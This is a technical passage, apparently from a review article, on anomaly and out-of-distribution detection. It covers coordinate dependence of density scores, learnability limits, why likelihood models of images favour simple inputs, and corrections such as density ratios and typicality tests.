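The integrand is positive, so the new coordinate increases with the old one and the map is invertible. The lower bound on s keeps the integral finite. Only the last coordinate has changed, so the stretch factor is the derivative of the integral, p⁺/s. Dividing p⁺ by this factor leaves s. The furnace is a special case in which the desired score is 1/(2x²), so the integrand is 4t³ and the integral is x⁴.

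The same recipe can make a detector fail. Le Lan and Dinh take a ball of normal inputs that holds less than half the probability. They set s to 0.1 inside the ball and 1 everywhere else, with a smooth transition. In the new coordinates, a density detector flags the normal inputs in the ball and accepts every true anomaly. Other coordinates would let the detector make no mistakes, but constructing them requires putting the right score into the formula, and having that score would make the detector unnecessary.

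Fixing the distribution in the new coordinates does not determine which inputs are anomalies. Several methods, including normalizing flows, train a network to turn normal data into a standard Gaussian, but odd inputs are not guaranteed to fall in the Gaussian's tails. Proposition 2 shows that in two or more dimensions, for any two points inside the region, some continuous invertible map swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

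The swap takes four steps:

1. Replace each coordinate by its percentile, given the coordinates before it. This spreads the data evenly over a cube.
2. Stretch the cube until a ball centred midway between the two points, and large enough to contain both, fits inside it.
3. Turn the ball in shells. The shell that contains the two points turns by half a circle, so they change places. Shells further out turn by less, and the outermost does not move. Turning preserves volume, so the data stay evenly spread.
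4. Undo the stretch and the percentiles.

(This does not work on a line, because the only continuous invertible maps that preserve a distribution there either leave every point in place or reverse the whole line.) A representation in which intact bottles follow a Gaussian distribution might therefore place a photograph of a cracked bottle in the tail or near the centre, and the Gaussian shape does not determine which.

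The theorems remove the reason for expecting a detector to succeed on pixels from a camera above a conveyor belt, but they don't predict that it will fail. Le Lan and Dinh concede that engineers rarely choose coordinates to defeat a detector, and Shell No5's *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations* (2020), a blog post on an earlier version of their paper, adds that density-based methods are common and fairly successful. Still, pixel values are not a neutral description, since manufacturers tune sensors for particular uses and software compresses and resizes the images. Discarding irrelevant features isn't a complete remedy. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a detector with only meaningful variables is still vulnerable, because one can stretch each variable's axis separately.

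Particle physicists face this problem when they search for new physics at the Large Hadron Collider. They first choose which quantities, or coordinates, to compute from each collision, and then often select the events of lowest density. According to *Anomaly detection under coordinate transformations*, the sensitivity of such a search can depend on the initial choice of coordinates.

### White specks on a black image

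Le Lan and Dinh also give an example that leaves the coordinates unchanged. They draw 15,625 pixels at random and arrange them in a square. Each pixel is a point in colour space, with values for red, green and blue. Most are almost black and are spread evenly over a cube with sides of 10 units. A few are white, and even fewer are a particular dark grey. Each of these two colours fills a cube with sides of 1 unit.

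| Colour | Expected number of pixels | Share of pixels | Volume in colour space | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-black | 15,608 | 99.89% | 1,000 | 0.0010 |
| White | 16 | 0.10% | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Dark grey | 1 or 2 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.0001 |

Someone who looks at the image sees a black square with white specks and would call the specks the anomalies. The density rule flags the dark grey pixels, which the eye can hardly tell from the black ones. It can't separate white from near-black at all, since their densities are equal: the near-black pixels are a thousand times more numerous but occupy a thousand times the volume. (The paper prints the weight of white among the white and near-black pixels as 1001⁻³. The equal densities it reports require 1/1001, and with the printed weight the image would almost certainly contain no white pixels.)

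Using probabilities instead of densities avoids the dependence on volume, but someone must choose the categories. If black, white and dark grey are separate categories, dark grey is the rarest, but if dark grey counts as black, white is the rarest. Le Lan and Dinh make the same point about text, where the probability of an input depends on how a designer divides text into units and which variants of a word the designer treats as the same.

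### Should the verdict depend on the coordinates?

Le Lan and Dinh think that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on how the data are encoded. They propose that, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, a detector's results "should be invariant to any continuous invertible reparametrization". They argue by analogy with classification. A photograph records an object, and the label belongs to the object. If we re-encode a picture of a bottle without losing information, it still shows a bottle, and we can still classify it perfectly by decoding it and applying a perfect classifier for the old encoding. They want "anomaly" to work the same way, but density-based methods break this principle.

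According to TransferLab, reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the paper mainly because they did not accept this principle. The journal *Entropy* later published the paper. TransferLab agrees with the reviewers and supports their view with a story about an unlucky experiment.

Some physicists know that particles' states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one of n equal intervals, where the density is half as high. They want to find that interval. Their instrument can only compare two particles at a time, so they record each particle's percentile, the fraction of other particles with a lower state. Percentiles are spread evenly no matter which interval has the lower density, so the physicists' beliefs about which one it is will not change, however many records they collect.

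A method that obeys the principle must classify each particle the same way whether it receives states or percentiles. It can't find the dip from percentiles, so it can't find it from states either, although a simple histogram of the states would show it. TransferLab calculates that for at least one position of the dip, at most 2/n of the region the method flags lies inside the dip, which is 2% with a hundred intervals. For a single variable, a method that learns only from normal data and obeys the principle amounts to a list of percentiles that somebody chose before seeing any data.

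This is a good argument against demanding invariance from a one-class learner. But the physicists in the story know to look for a dip on the scale of the state itself, rather than its square or its percentile. A one-class learner lacks this knowledge, which the physicists did not get from normal particles.

The blog post by Shell No5 also calls the principle too strong and suggests a weaker one, in which a detector's output should stay the same only under changes that a user knows are irrelevant. For example, rotating or shifting a whole system of particles should not change its density. Similarly, a model for the conveyor belt would assign the same density to a bottle wherever it stands in the frame. This rule is useful because it draws on knowledge about bottles and cameras.

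The two sides largely agree on what this means in practice. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density-based detection needs explicit prior knowledge. TransferLab concludes that practitioners are responsible for matching the method to the representation. It also lists three assumptions under which low density is good evidence of an anomaly: anomalies overlap little with normal data, are rare, and are not concentrated in one place. The last assumption depends on the coordinates too, since furnace faults spread evenly over the temperature scale are bunched towards the cold end of the radiated-heat scale.

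So the case for prior assumptions doesn't depend on the disputed principle. Someone who accepts the principle needs information beyond the density of normal data, and someone who rejects it needs a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

### Comparing two densities instead of reading one

One way to state the missing assumption is to specify a reference distribution, with density q, for where anomalies fall. A detector can then score each input x by the ratio p⁺(x)/q(x). A low ratio means that x is more typical of the expected anomalies than of the normal data. A change of coordinates divides both densities at each input by the same stretch factor, so their ratio does not change.

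TransferLab derives the same ranking from a mixture model. If a share ε of future inputs are anomalies, Bayes' rule gives the probability that x is one of them:

P(anomaly | x) = εq(x) / ((1 − ε)p⁺(x) + εq(x)).

This probability rises as p⁺/q falls. The value of ε affects the probabilities but not the order of the inputs.

For the furnace, suppose that 1% of readings come from faults. The operator's beliefs about the faults then determine which readings look suspicious:

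| Where faults fall | Ratio p⁺/q | Chance of a fault at x = 0.1 | Chance of a fault at x = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over temperature | 2x | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Evenly over temperature squared | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Evenly over radiated heat | 1/(2x²) | 0.02% | 1.9% |

The first row ranks readings in the same order as the density of X, and the last row in the same order as the density of Z. Thresholding a density is therefore the same as thresholding a density ratio whose reference is uniform in the data's given coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh credit this interpretation to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. An operator who relies on the temperature sensor's density has assumed the first row's reference, perhaps without noticing. The ratio is invariant only if the operator converts q together with p⁺. If the operator instead chooses a new uniform reference on each scale, the original disagreement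 returns.

A detector can estimate the ratio without estimating either density, by training a classifier to tell normal inputs from an equal number of samples from q. The best possible classifier gives x the probability p⁺/(p⁺ + q) of being normal, which ranks inputs in the same order as p⁺/q. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel treated the search for regions of low density as a classification problem of this kind in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005). The NeurIPS review of *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* (2020) also describes contrasting normal data with a general background distribution as not new, but credits the paper with showing that it works for modern image models.

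The invariance requires a guess about q. Researchers have used normal data with added noise, the distribution implied by an image compressor, and broad collections of images, and each choice gives low ratios to different inputs. If q consists of noisy copies of the normal photographs, a grainy picture of a green bottle gets a low ratio, which is what the camera engineer wants. The drinks can is unlikely under both distributions, so a recycler has no reason to expect a low ratio for it. The bottler would want a q made of cracked bottles, though all three can use the same p⁺. TransferLab warns that a good q may be hard to define when nobody knows how the data were processed before they reached the detector.

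### No score beats chance against every anomaly

Zhang and colleagues prove that no score computed without a reference distribution can work against all anomalies. They consider a detector that is given the exact normal distribution P, computes a score from each input, and uses it to classify the input as coming from P or from another distribution Q. Unless the score almost always identifies the input uniquely, some Q different from P produces exactly the same distribution of scores. Against this Q, the detector flags anomalies and normal inputs at the same rate, so its AUROC is 0.5.

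Their illustration uses a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, with log-density as the score. The log-density depends only on a point's distance from the origin. Suppose we flip the sign of the second coordinate of every normal point whose coordinates have opposite signs. All points end up in two of the four quadrants, with their distances unchanged. We could also move each point along its circle around the origin to the diagonal line where both coordinates are equal. In a plot, the line is easy to distinguish from the round cloud of normal points, but the scores have the same distribution, so a detector that scores one point at a time does no better than chance.

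A score reduces many numbers to one, so Q can differ from P in whatever the score discards. A different score would detect the diagonal line but miss something else. Density ratios have the same limitation: a ratio with the right reference is the best possible score against that reference, but it is weaker at detecting other anomalies.

The theorem does not apply to the furnace, since the score 2x identifies the temperature. This helps little, because a detector that flags low values of 2x does worse than chance on faults that overheat the furnace.

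### Do anomalies ever occur among normal data?

Zhang and colleagues agree with Le Lan and Dinh that a detection task must specify its anomalies, but reject their doubts about using density to detect them. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs where its density is above zero. An invertible change of coordinates can't make a zero density positive. If all anomalies lie outside the support of the normal data, every normal input has a higher density than every anomaly in any coordinate system, so a perfect density model makes no mistakes.

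They find this assumption reasonable for common pairs of image collections. Nobody would expect to get a photograph of a house number by sampling from CIFAR-10's distribution of animals and vehicles, even with unlimited samples. They admit that no test can confirm this. If it is true, estimation error must explain why some density models assign higher density to house numbers than to the images they were trained on.

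Zhang and colleagues also argue that overlapping supports would have strange consequences: no detector could be perfect, and a wrong model could beat the right one. To demonstrate this, they took a Glow network already trained on CIFAR-10 and treated its distribution as the truth, so that the true density was known. They then briefly trained a second network on 40,000 samples from the first. The second network was a worse model of the data, but it distinguished the first network's samples from photographs of celebrities' faces with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the true density. Zhang and colleagues count this against the idea that the supports overlap. One can also take it as a small demonstration of Le Lan and Dinh's thesis that the true density need not be the best score.

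Le Lan and Dinh reply that a tiny amount of Gaussian noise in each pixel makes the density positive everywhere, so the supports do overlap. They add that, in general, nobody knows whether anomalies fall outside the support, and that researchers commonly assume that normal data include a few anomalies.

The noise argument holds even though a house number would have an extremely small density among noisy animal pictures. In high dimensions, an ordinary change of coordinates can make up for an enormous difference in density. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a map that halves distances along every axis in one part of the space multiplies the density there by 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. A change of coordinates cannot make up the difference when one of the densities is exactly zero.

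If Zhang and colleagues are right that the supports are disjoint, a detector given the exact support of the bottle photographs can flag everything outside it. But if normal bottles always appear in daylight, this includes the bottle at dusk as well as the drinks can, and the recycler wants an alarm only for the can. The set of inputs that are never normal is then the same in any coordinates, but it still includes some that a given user wants the detector to accept.

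### What a learner can guarantee, and from which assumptions

Knowing the support perfectly is itself a strong assumption. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies what a learner can achieve from a finite sample of normal data. The learner's prior assumptions are a list of possible pairs, each with a normal distribution and a distribution of anomalies. One pair is real, but the learner is not told which. At test time a share ε of the inputs are anomalies, and the learner succeeds if its error rate comes close to the best possible.

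A learning guarantee can be uniform or non-uniform. It is uniform if a number of samples known in advance is enough, whichever pair is real. It is non-uniform if the learner will eventually collect enough samples and stop, but no limit on their number holds for every pair.

| What the learner may assume | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| The supports don't overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
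| A gap of known width separates the supports | Possible | Possible if the normal support has a known maximum size |
| The supports don't overlap, and the normal or the anomalous density changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Possible | Possible if the normal support has a known maximum size |
| The supports don't overlap, and the normal support is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
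| As in the previous row, and the normal data have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

The first row concerns the assumption that Zhang and colleagues rely on, which is enough for a detector that is given the normal distribution but not for one that has to learn it. Any finite sample fits infinitely many pairs, so it does not determine whether the space between two training points belongs to the normal data or to the anomalies. A learner that treats the space as normal may miss every anomaly, and one that treats it as anomalous may flag most normal inputs. No learner can keep its expected error below ε(1 − ε) for every pair. With 10% anomalies (ε = 0.1), this limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a detector that never flags anything.

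Garov and Chaudhuri report that Fang, Li and colleagues had already shown in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that uniform learning fails under this assumption when the learner chooses from a limited class of rules. Fang, Li and colleagues conjectured that learning would succeed whenever a perfect rule exists within a class simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. Garov and Chaudhuri disprove the conjecture with a very simple class, in which each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. A supervised learner would eventually see the exception with a label, but a learner that sees only normal numbers always has infinitely many other numbers that could be the exception, however many it has seen.

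Simple methods achieve the positive results. If the gap between normal inputs and anomalies is wider than a known distance d, the learner can draw a ball of radius d around every training point and accept any input inside a ball. No anomaly can be that close to a normal input, and as the sample grows, the balls cover almost all normal data. If the support is convex, the learner can accept the convex hull of the training points. This fails when most of the normal data lie on the rim of a disc, because the hull touches the rim only at training points and misses nearly all the other normal data there. The condition in the fifth row excludes such cases.

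Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have such helpful properties. That seems plausible for cans and bottles, but their error rate counts only inputs from the two distributions in the real pair. If the pair consists of bottles photographed in daylight and drinks cans, the learner can raise an alarm at every bottle photographed at dusk without increasing its error rate.

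The known distance d also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a different furnace normally runs at temperatures between 0.5 and 1, and fails by cooling below 0.4. A learner given that the gap is wider than 0.09 can use balls of that radius on the temperature scale and will never accept a failure. On the scale of radiated heat, the coldest normal reading is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 and the failures lie below 0.4⁴ = 0.0256. A ball of radius 0.09 around that normal reading extends below zero, so the same learner accepts every failure.

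## Why density models of images respond to low-level statistics

An image's likelihood is the density that a trained model assigns to it. Before 2018, many researchers expected unfamiliar images to have low likelihoods. They reasoned that because total probability is fixed, a model that assigns high density to its training data should have little probability left for anything else.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

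Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this expectation in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed likelihoods for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Images in both sets have 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and tested it on MNIST's handwritten digits.

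The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, unseen images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, unseen images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

The gap between house numbers and unseen CIFAR-10 images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image. The likelihood of the house numbers is therefore higher by a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴.

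PixelCNN, which predicts an image's values one after another, and a variational autoencoder produced the same wrong ranking as Glow. Averaging five Glow models with different starting points barely changed the gap, and the ranking was wrong throughout training. The failure occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same failure.

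Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A detector above the conveyor belt that used this kind of model might therefore rate a blank frame as more normal than any bottle.

### Low contrast raises the likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result through the mean and variance of pixel values. Suppose that images from another distribution Q have the same average pixel values as the normal data. A second-order approximation of log p around that average gives

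E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P⁺[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H(Σ_Q − Σ_P⁺)},

where H contains the second derivatives of log p at the average image, and the Σs are covariance matrices. If log p curves downward there, as it does near a peak, images that vary less around the average have higher likelihoods.

A Gaussian model can assign higher density to new data than to its training data just because the new data vary less. Suppose the model and its training data have variance 4, and the new data have the same mean but variance 1. The new data's average log-density is then higher by (4 − 1)/(2 × 4) = 0.375 nats, or 0.54 bits, per value. Over 3,072 independent values, as many as in a 32 × 32 color image, the difference is about 1,660 bits.

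The house numbers in SVHN have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but less variance. Summed over the 1,024 pixels, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For a version of Glow that stretches volume equally for every image, the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the trained parameters. The team trained this version and confirmed the ranking. They also moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihoods of both datasets. By this account, fog on the camera lens could make a detector score a bottle as more normal.

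The team calls the approximation crude, and the formula doesn't apply to the ordinary Glow, whose stretching varies from image to image. Variance also can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't depend on how pixels are arranged.

### Where the bits go

The chain rule of probability splits the likelihood of an image into one term for each value:

−log₂ p(x) = Σ −log₂ p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1}), summed over d = 1, …, 3,072.

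Each term is the number of bits needed to encode one value, given the values before it. With no information, a value between 0 and 255 takes 8 bits. A pixel in a patch of clear sky takes few bits because the neighbouring pixels almost determine it, while a pixel in fur or gravel is harder to predict and takes more. Smoothness, contrast and local correlation affect thousands of terms at once.

The identity of the object matters far less. Naming one of ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so knowing the class can save an ideal model at most 3.3 bits per image on average, even counting all the help it gives in predicting pixels. Glow uses about 10,640 bits to encode an unseen CIFAR-10 image. Improving the prediction of each value by 0.01 bits saves 31 bits, which lowers the training loss more than perfect knowledge of the class would.

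The next table illustrates the consequence with invented bit counts. Each value takes 2 bits in a smooth area and 5 in a textured one. An image that shows a house number takes another 20 bits, which corresponds to the model giving such images a probability of about one in a million.

| | Frog | House number |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth values | 1,536 × 2 = 3,072 bits | 2,688 × 2 = 5,376 bits |
| Textured values | 1,536 × 5 = 7,680 bits | 384 × 5 = 1,920 bits |
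| Extra cost of an unusual object | 0 bits | 20 bits |
| Total | 10,752 bits | 7,316 bits |
| Bits per dimension | 3.50 | 2.38 |

The house-number image still has a much higher likelihood. The order would reverse only if the model gave house numbers, as a kind of object, a probability below 2⁻³⁴⁵⁶, which is a penalty of more than 3,456 bits.

### Correcting for complexity

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) directly tested how smoothness affects likelihood. They averaged images of random noise over increasingly large blocks of pixels, then enlarged the results to the original size. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned steadily higher likelihoods as the blocks grew, although none of the images contained recognizable content.

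They then measured complexity by the size of an image after lossless compression, such as PNG. Across a dozen image collections, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. File size alone would have detected anomalies about as accurately as the likelihood.

Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's cost:

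S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x), with the first term also in bits per dimension.

A compressor implicitly assigns an image the probability 2 to the power of minus its compressed length in bits. S is therefore a density ratio, with the compressor as the reference distribution. These are the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
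|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform colour | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10, unseen images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The last row should be 0.5 because its images are normal. Serrà and colleagues compared each test set with the training images, so part of Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 probably reflects the difference between training images and unseen ones. PixelCNN++ hardly separates normal images from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other classes of object.

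The correction relies on a general-purpose compressor handling anomalies well relative to the trained model, so the correction is likely to miss new objects whose textures resemble those in the training data, such as a green glass jar among green bottles.

### Cancelling the background

Density models of DNA sequences have a similar problem. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a recurrent network on fragments of 250 letters from ten classes of bacteria, then tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The network's likelihood separated the new classes from the original ten with an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on GC-content, the share of the letters G and C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. An unknown bacterium can therefore receive a high likelihood because of its overall composition.

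Ren and colleagues treat an input as a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, and assume that the two are independent, so that p(x) = p(x_B)p(x_S). They train a second model, p₀, on copies of the normal data in which they replace some letters or pixel values at random, typically 10% to 20% of them. This destroys specific patterns but largely preserves overall composition. If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the score

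log p(x) − log p₀(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S).

| Normal data | Anomalies | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |

On the clothing pictures, the uncorrected likelihood correlated at 0.85 with the share of black background pixels. The ratio removed this influence, but the clothes it scored lowest were those with rare patterns, including striped dresses and sandals with high ropes. These would be false alarms for a shop trying to find handwritten digits among its product photographs.

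The method assumes that anomalies differ from normal data in the patterns that random replacement destroys. If a bottling plant installs a conveyor belt of the wrong colour, both models may lower the image's likelihood by the same factor, so the effect cancels when their scores are compared. Tuning also introduced some information about anomalies, because the team chose the replacement rate using other outliers, such as grey versions of CIFAR-10 images and bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, although they found that simulated outliers could be used instead.

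The second model can also be trained on a much broader collection. Schirrmeister and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images in 2020, according to Zhang and colleagues. CIFAR-10 is a small subset of natural images and shares edges, smooth areas and other local features with the rest. The ratio cancels these features and leaves what is specific to CIFAR-10. This works if anomalies look like other natural photographs. A sensor fault that resembles no photograph is improbable under both models, so its ratio may not be low.

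### What a normalizing flow learns

A flow trained on clothes has never processed a digit, so its high likelihoods for digits need an explanation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found one in the layers from which many flows are built. A coupling layer divides the values of an image into a visible part a and a hidden part b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

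(b + t(a)) · exp(s(a)),

where a neural network computes the shift t and the scale s. The log-likelihood contains the sum of the values of s, so training favours large scales. But large scales also enlarge the output, and the flow's final Gaussian gives low density to large outputs. The network can satisfy both demands only if b + t(a) is close to zero, which means predicting the hidden pixels from the visible ones.

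Many flows divide an image like a checkerboard, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Copying those neighbours is a good way to predict the hidden pixels in almost any image with smooth areas. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on images of clothes easily predicted the hidden pixels in images of digits. When they hid half of the image instead, the first layer predicted it poorly, but later layers succeeded because earlier ones had encoded information about each half in the other.

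Changing the architecture while keeping the same training data changed the ranking. When the team narrowed the networks that compute s and t so that they could no longer copy local detail, the flow trained on clothes gave digits lower likelihoods than clothes. A flow trained on celebrities' faces also improved, but still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than faces. This correction assumes that large-scale structure matters more than local detail, and may make a flow less sensitive to a hairline crack.

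The team also trained flows explicitly to give low likelihood to a second collection of images. A flow trained this way could learn to separate CIFAR-10 from the faces, but it then gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, so training against one kind of anomaly did not enable it to detect another.

Their explanation is that the training objective does not determine how much density a model assigns to images outside the training set. They prove that for any density, any finite training set and any finite list of other images, there is a second density that has the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on the listed ones. They construct it by drawing balls around the training images, small enough to hold at most half of the probability together. They keep the density inside these balls unchanged and move the remaining probability into tiny balls around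 the listed images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so which one a model learns depends on the inductive bias of its architecture and training procedure.

A flow trained on features from EfficientNet, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.06 for a flow trained on pixels. Using these features assumes that relevant anomalies differ from normal images in ways that helped the network tell ImageNet's classes apart. A scratch or a slight change of colour may barely affect them.

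### Typicality tests in practice

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, 2019) applied a typicality test to models of images. Such a test flags unusually high densities as well as low ones. Their version averages −log p(x) over a batch of M images and measures how far this average lies from the training data's average. They set the threshold using batches resampled from held-out normal images.

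With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, but only 1% of normal batches. The test failed with other combinations of model and data. With PixelCNN trained on clothes, it flagged 1% of batches of 25 images of letters and 5% of normal batches. A Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same distribution of likelihoods as faces, so larger batches did not help.

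The test assumes that anomalies have an unusual average likelihood, so it misses a new object with ordinary smoothness and contrast. Batches can also hide anomalies. If one batch from the conveyor belt contains a smooth plastic can and a bottle speckled with noise, the can's high likelihood may offset the bottle's low one. Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications, images do not arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely anomalous.

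Zhang and colleagues interpret the success of typicality tests differently. If a model wrongly gives high likelihoods to some images outside the normal data, those likelihoods will lie far from the training average. A typicality test then works because it compensates for that error, so its success doesn't show that anomalies really have high density.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many current image generators use, learn to remove noise from images step by step. They can also provide likelihoods, or a bound on them that is the sum of one term per noise level. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the terms at low noise levels, where mainly fine detail remains to be restored. The paper therefore introduced a ratio that corrects for complexity.

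The problem has persisted. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) describes likelihood models as surprisingly brittle at this task. It applies the typicality test to single images instead of thresholding the likelihood, and reports significant gains on tests that include house numbers and constant images.

Complexity can also distort the likelihoods from a diffusion model of molecules. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) tested such a model on several sets of unfamiliar complexes, and the likelihoods wrongly indicated that one set, which had simple interactions, was familiar. Adding statistics about each input's path between data and noise corrected the error. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* also collects several statistics at different noise levels,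 partly to distinguish kinds of shift after detecting them.

Likelihoods can work well when the model is trained on features instead of pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) trained a diffusion model on the features of a pretrained image encoder, and the model gave high likelihoods to normal images and low ones to outliers. The paper attributes earlier failures to background statistics and low-level features in pixel space. So newer generative models still have the bias towards simple inputs, at least in the cases tested, and detectors that avoid it use additional statistics, corrections or features.

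### Estimation error and what a perfect model would leave

The estimation errors that Zhang and colleagues blame for the high likelihoods of house numbers can be small in total. Suppose a million normal images are equally probable and 10,000 anomalies have probability zero. A model that moves 1% of the probability evenly to the anomalies gives each of them a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ left for each normal image. Its average log-likelihood on normal data falls by only 0.01. With just 100 anomalies, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to rank them above the normal images, and only one in 10,000 images generated by the model would be an anomaly.

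There are far fewer smooth images than textured ones, so a little misplaced probability can give each smooth image a high likelihood. This could explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high likelihoods to house numbers but doesn't visibly generate them. Maximum-likelihood training penalizes a model heavily for giving a normal image almost no probability, but hardly at all for misplacing a little probability on smooth images. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to lower the likelihoods of particular outliers without reducing its likelihoods for normal images. Models without this particular error therefore exist, but ordinary training does not seem to produce them.

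A perfect model would assign no probability to images that never occur, but complexity would still affect how it ranks images that do. Suppose half of all normal bottle photographs are plain, with 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely variants, and half show elaborate reflections, with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ equally likely variants. Each plain photograph then has probability 2⁻¹⁰¹, and each one with reflections has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰¹. If one plain photograph in a million shows an unnoticed crack, each cracked variant has a probability of about 2⁻¹²¹. The perfect model therefore ranks a cracked plain bottle as far more normal than any intact bottle with elaborate reflections.

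## How features, augmentations and auxiliary outliers choose the anomalies

A detector that scores features instead of pixels can avoid the preference for smooth images, but the choice of features raises the scores of some deviations and lowers those of others. The choice of units, training task or extra data does the same. Engineers often make these choices without asking which deviations a user cares about.

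### Units and kernel widths

Suppose a detector measures the height and weight of each bottle and scores it by its distance from the average bottle. Bottle A is 4 mm taller than average but has average weight. Bottle B has average height but is 30 g heavier than average. If the detector records height in millimetres and weight in units of 10 g, A is 4 units from the average and B is 3, so A is more anomalous. Changing the weight unit to 5 g puts B 6 units from the average, which makes B more anomalous.

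Ruff and colleagues show how much scaling can matter with 3,772 records from a thyroid dataset, each containing six measurements. Their detector was a one-class support vector machine, which is equivalent to SVDD for the kernel they chose. Its best AUROC was 83.9% with the raw measurements and 98.6% after they scaled each measurement by its median and interquartile range. Scaling stops the measurement with the widest range from dominating the distance, but it assumes that a deviation should be judged relative to how much that measurement usually varies.

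The kernel's scale also affects which inputs count as anomalies. A common kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which treats two inputs as similar if they are close, and γ determines how close they must be. Suppose a plant fills bottles 20 cm and 30 cm tall, and a kernel density estimator places one bell-shaped bump at each height. If the bumps have a standard deviation of 1 cm, a 25 cm bottle has a density about 1,500 times lower than a 33 cm bottle. If the standard deviation is 5 cm, the 25 cm bottle has the higher density, by a factor of about 1.4. The narrow kernel suits a plant where an in-between size is a mistake, and the wide one suits a plant where the only problem is bottles too tall for the machine. Ruff and colleagues chose γ using a validation set with nine labelled anomalies, so their method did use a little information about the anomalies.

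The Mahalanobis distance removes the dependence on units. It is √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)), where μ is the mean of the normal data and Σ is their covariance matrix. If heights have a standard deviation of 2 mm and weights have one of 10 g, and the two are uncorrelated, A is 2 standard deviations from the mean and B is 3. If the standard deviations were instead 1 mm and 20 g, A would be at 4 and B at 1.5. The ranking now depends on how much the training bottles varied, which may have little to do with what the plant can tolerate.

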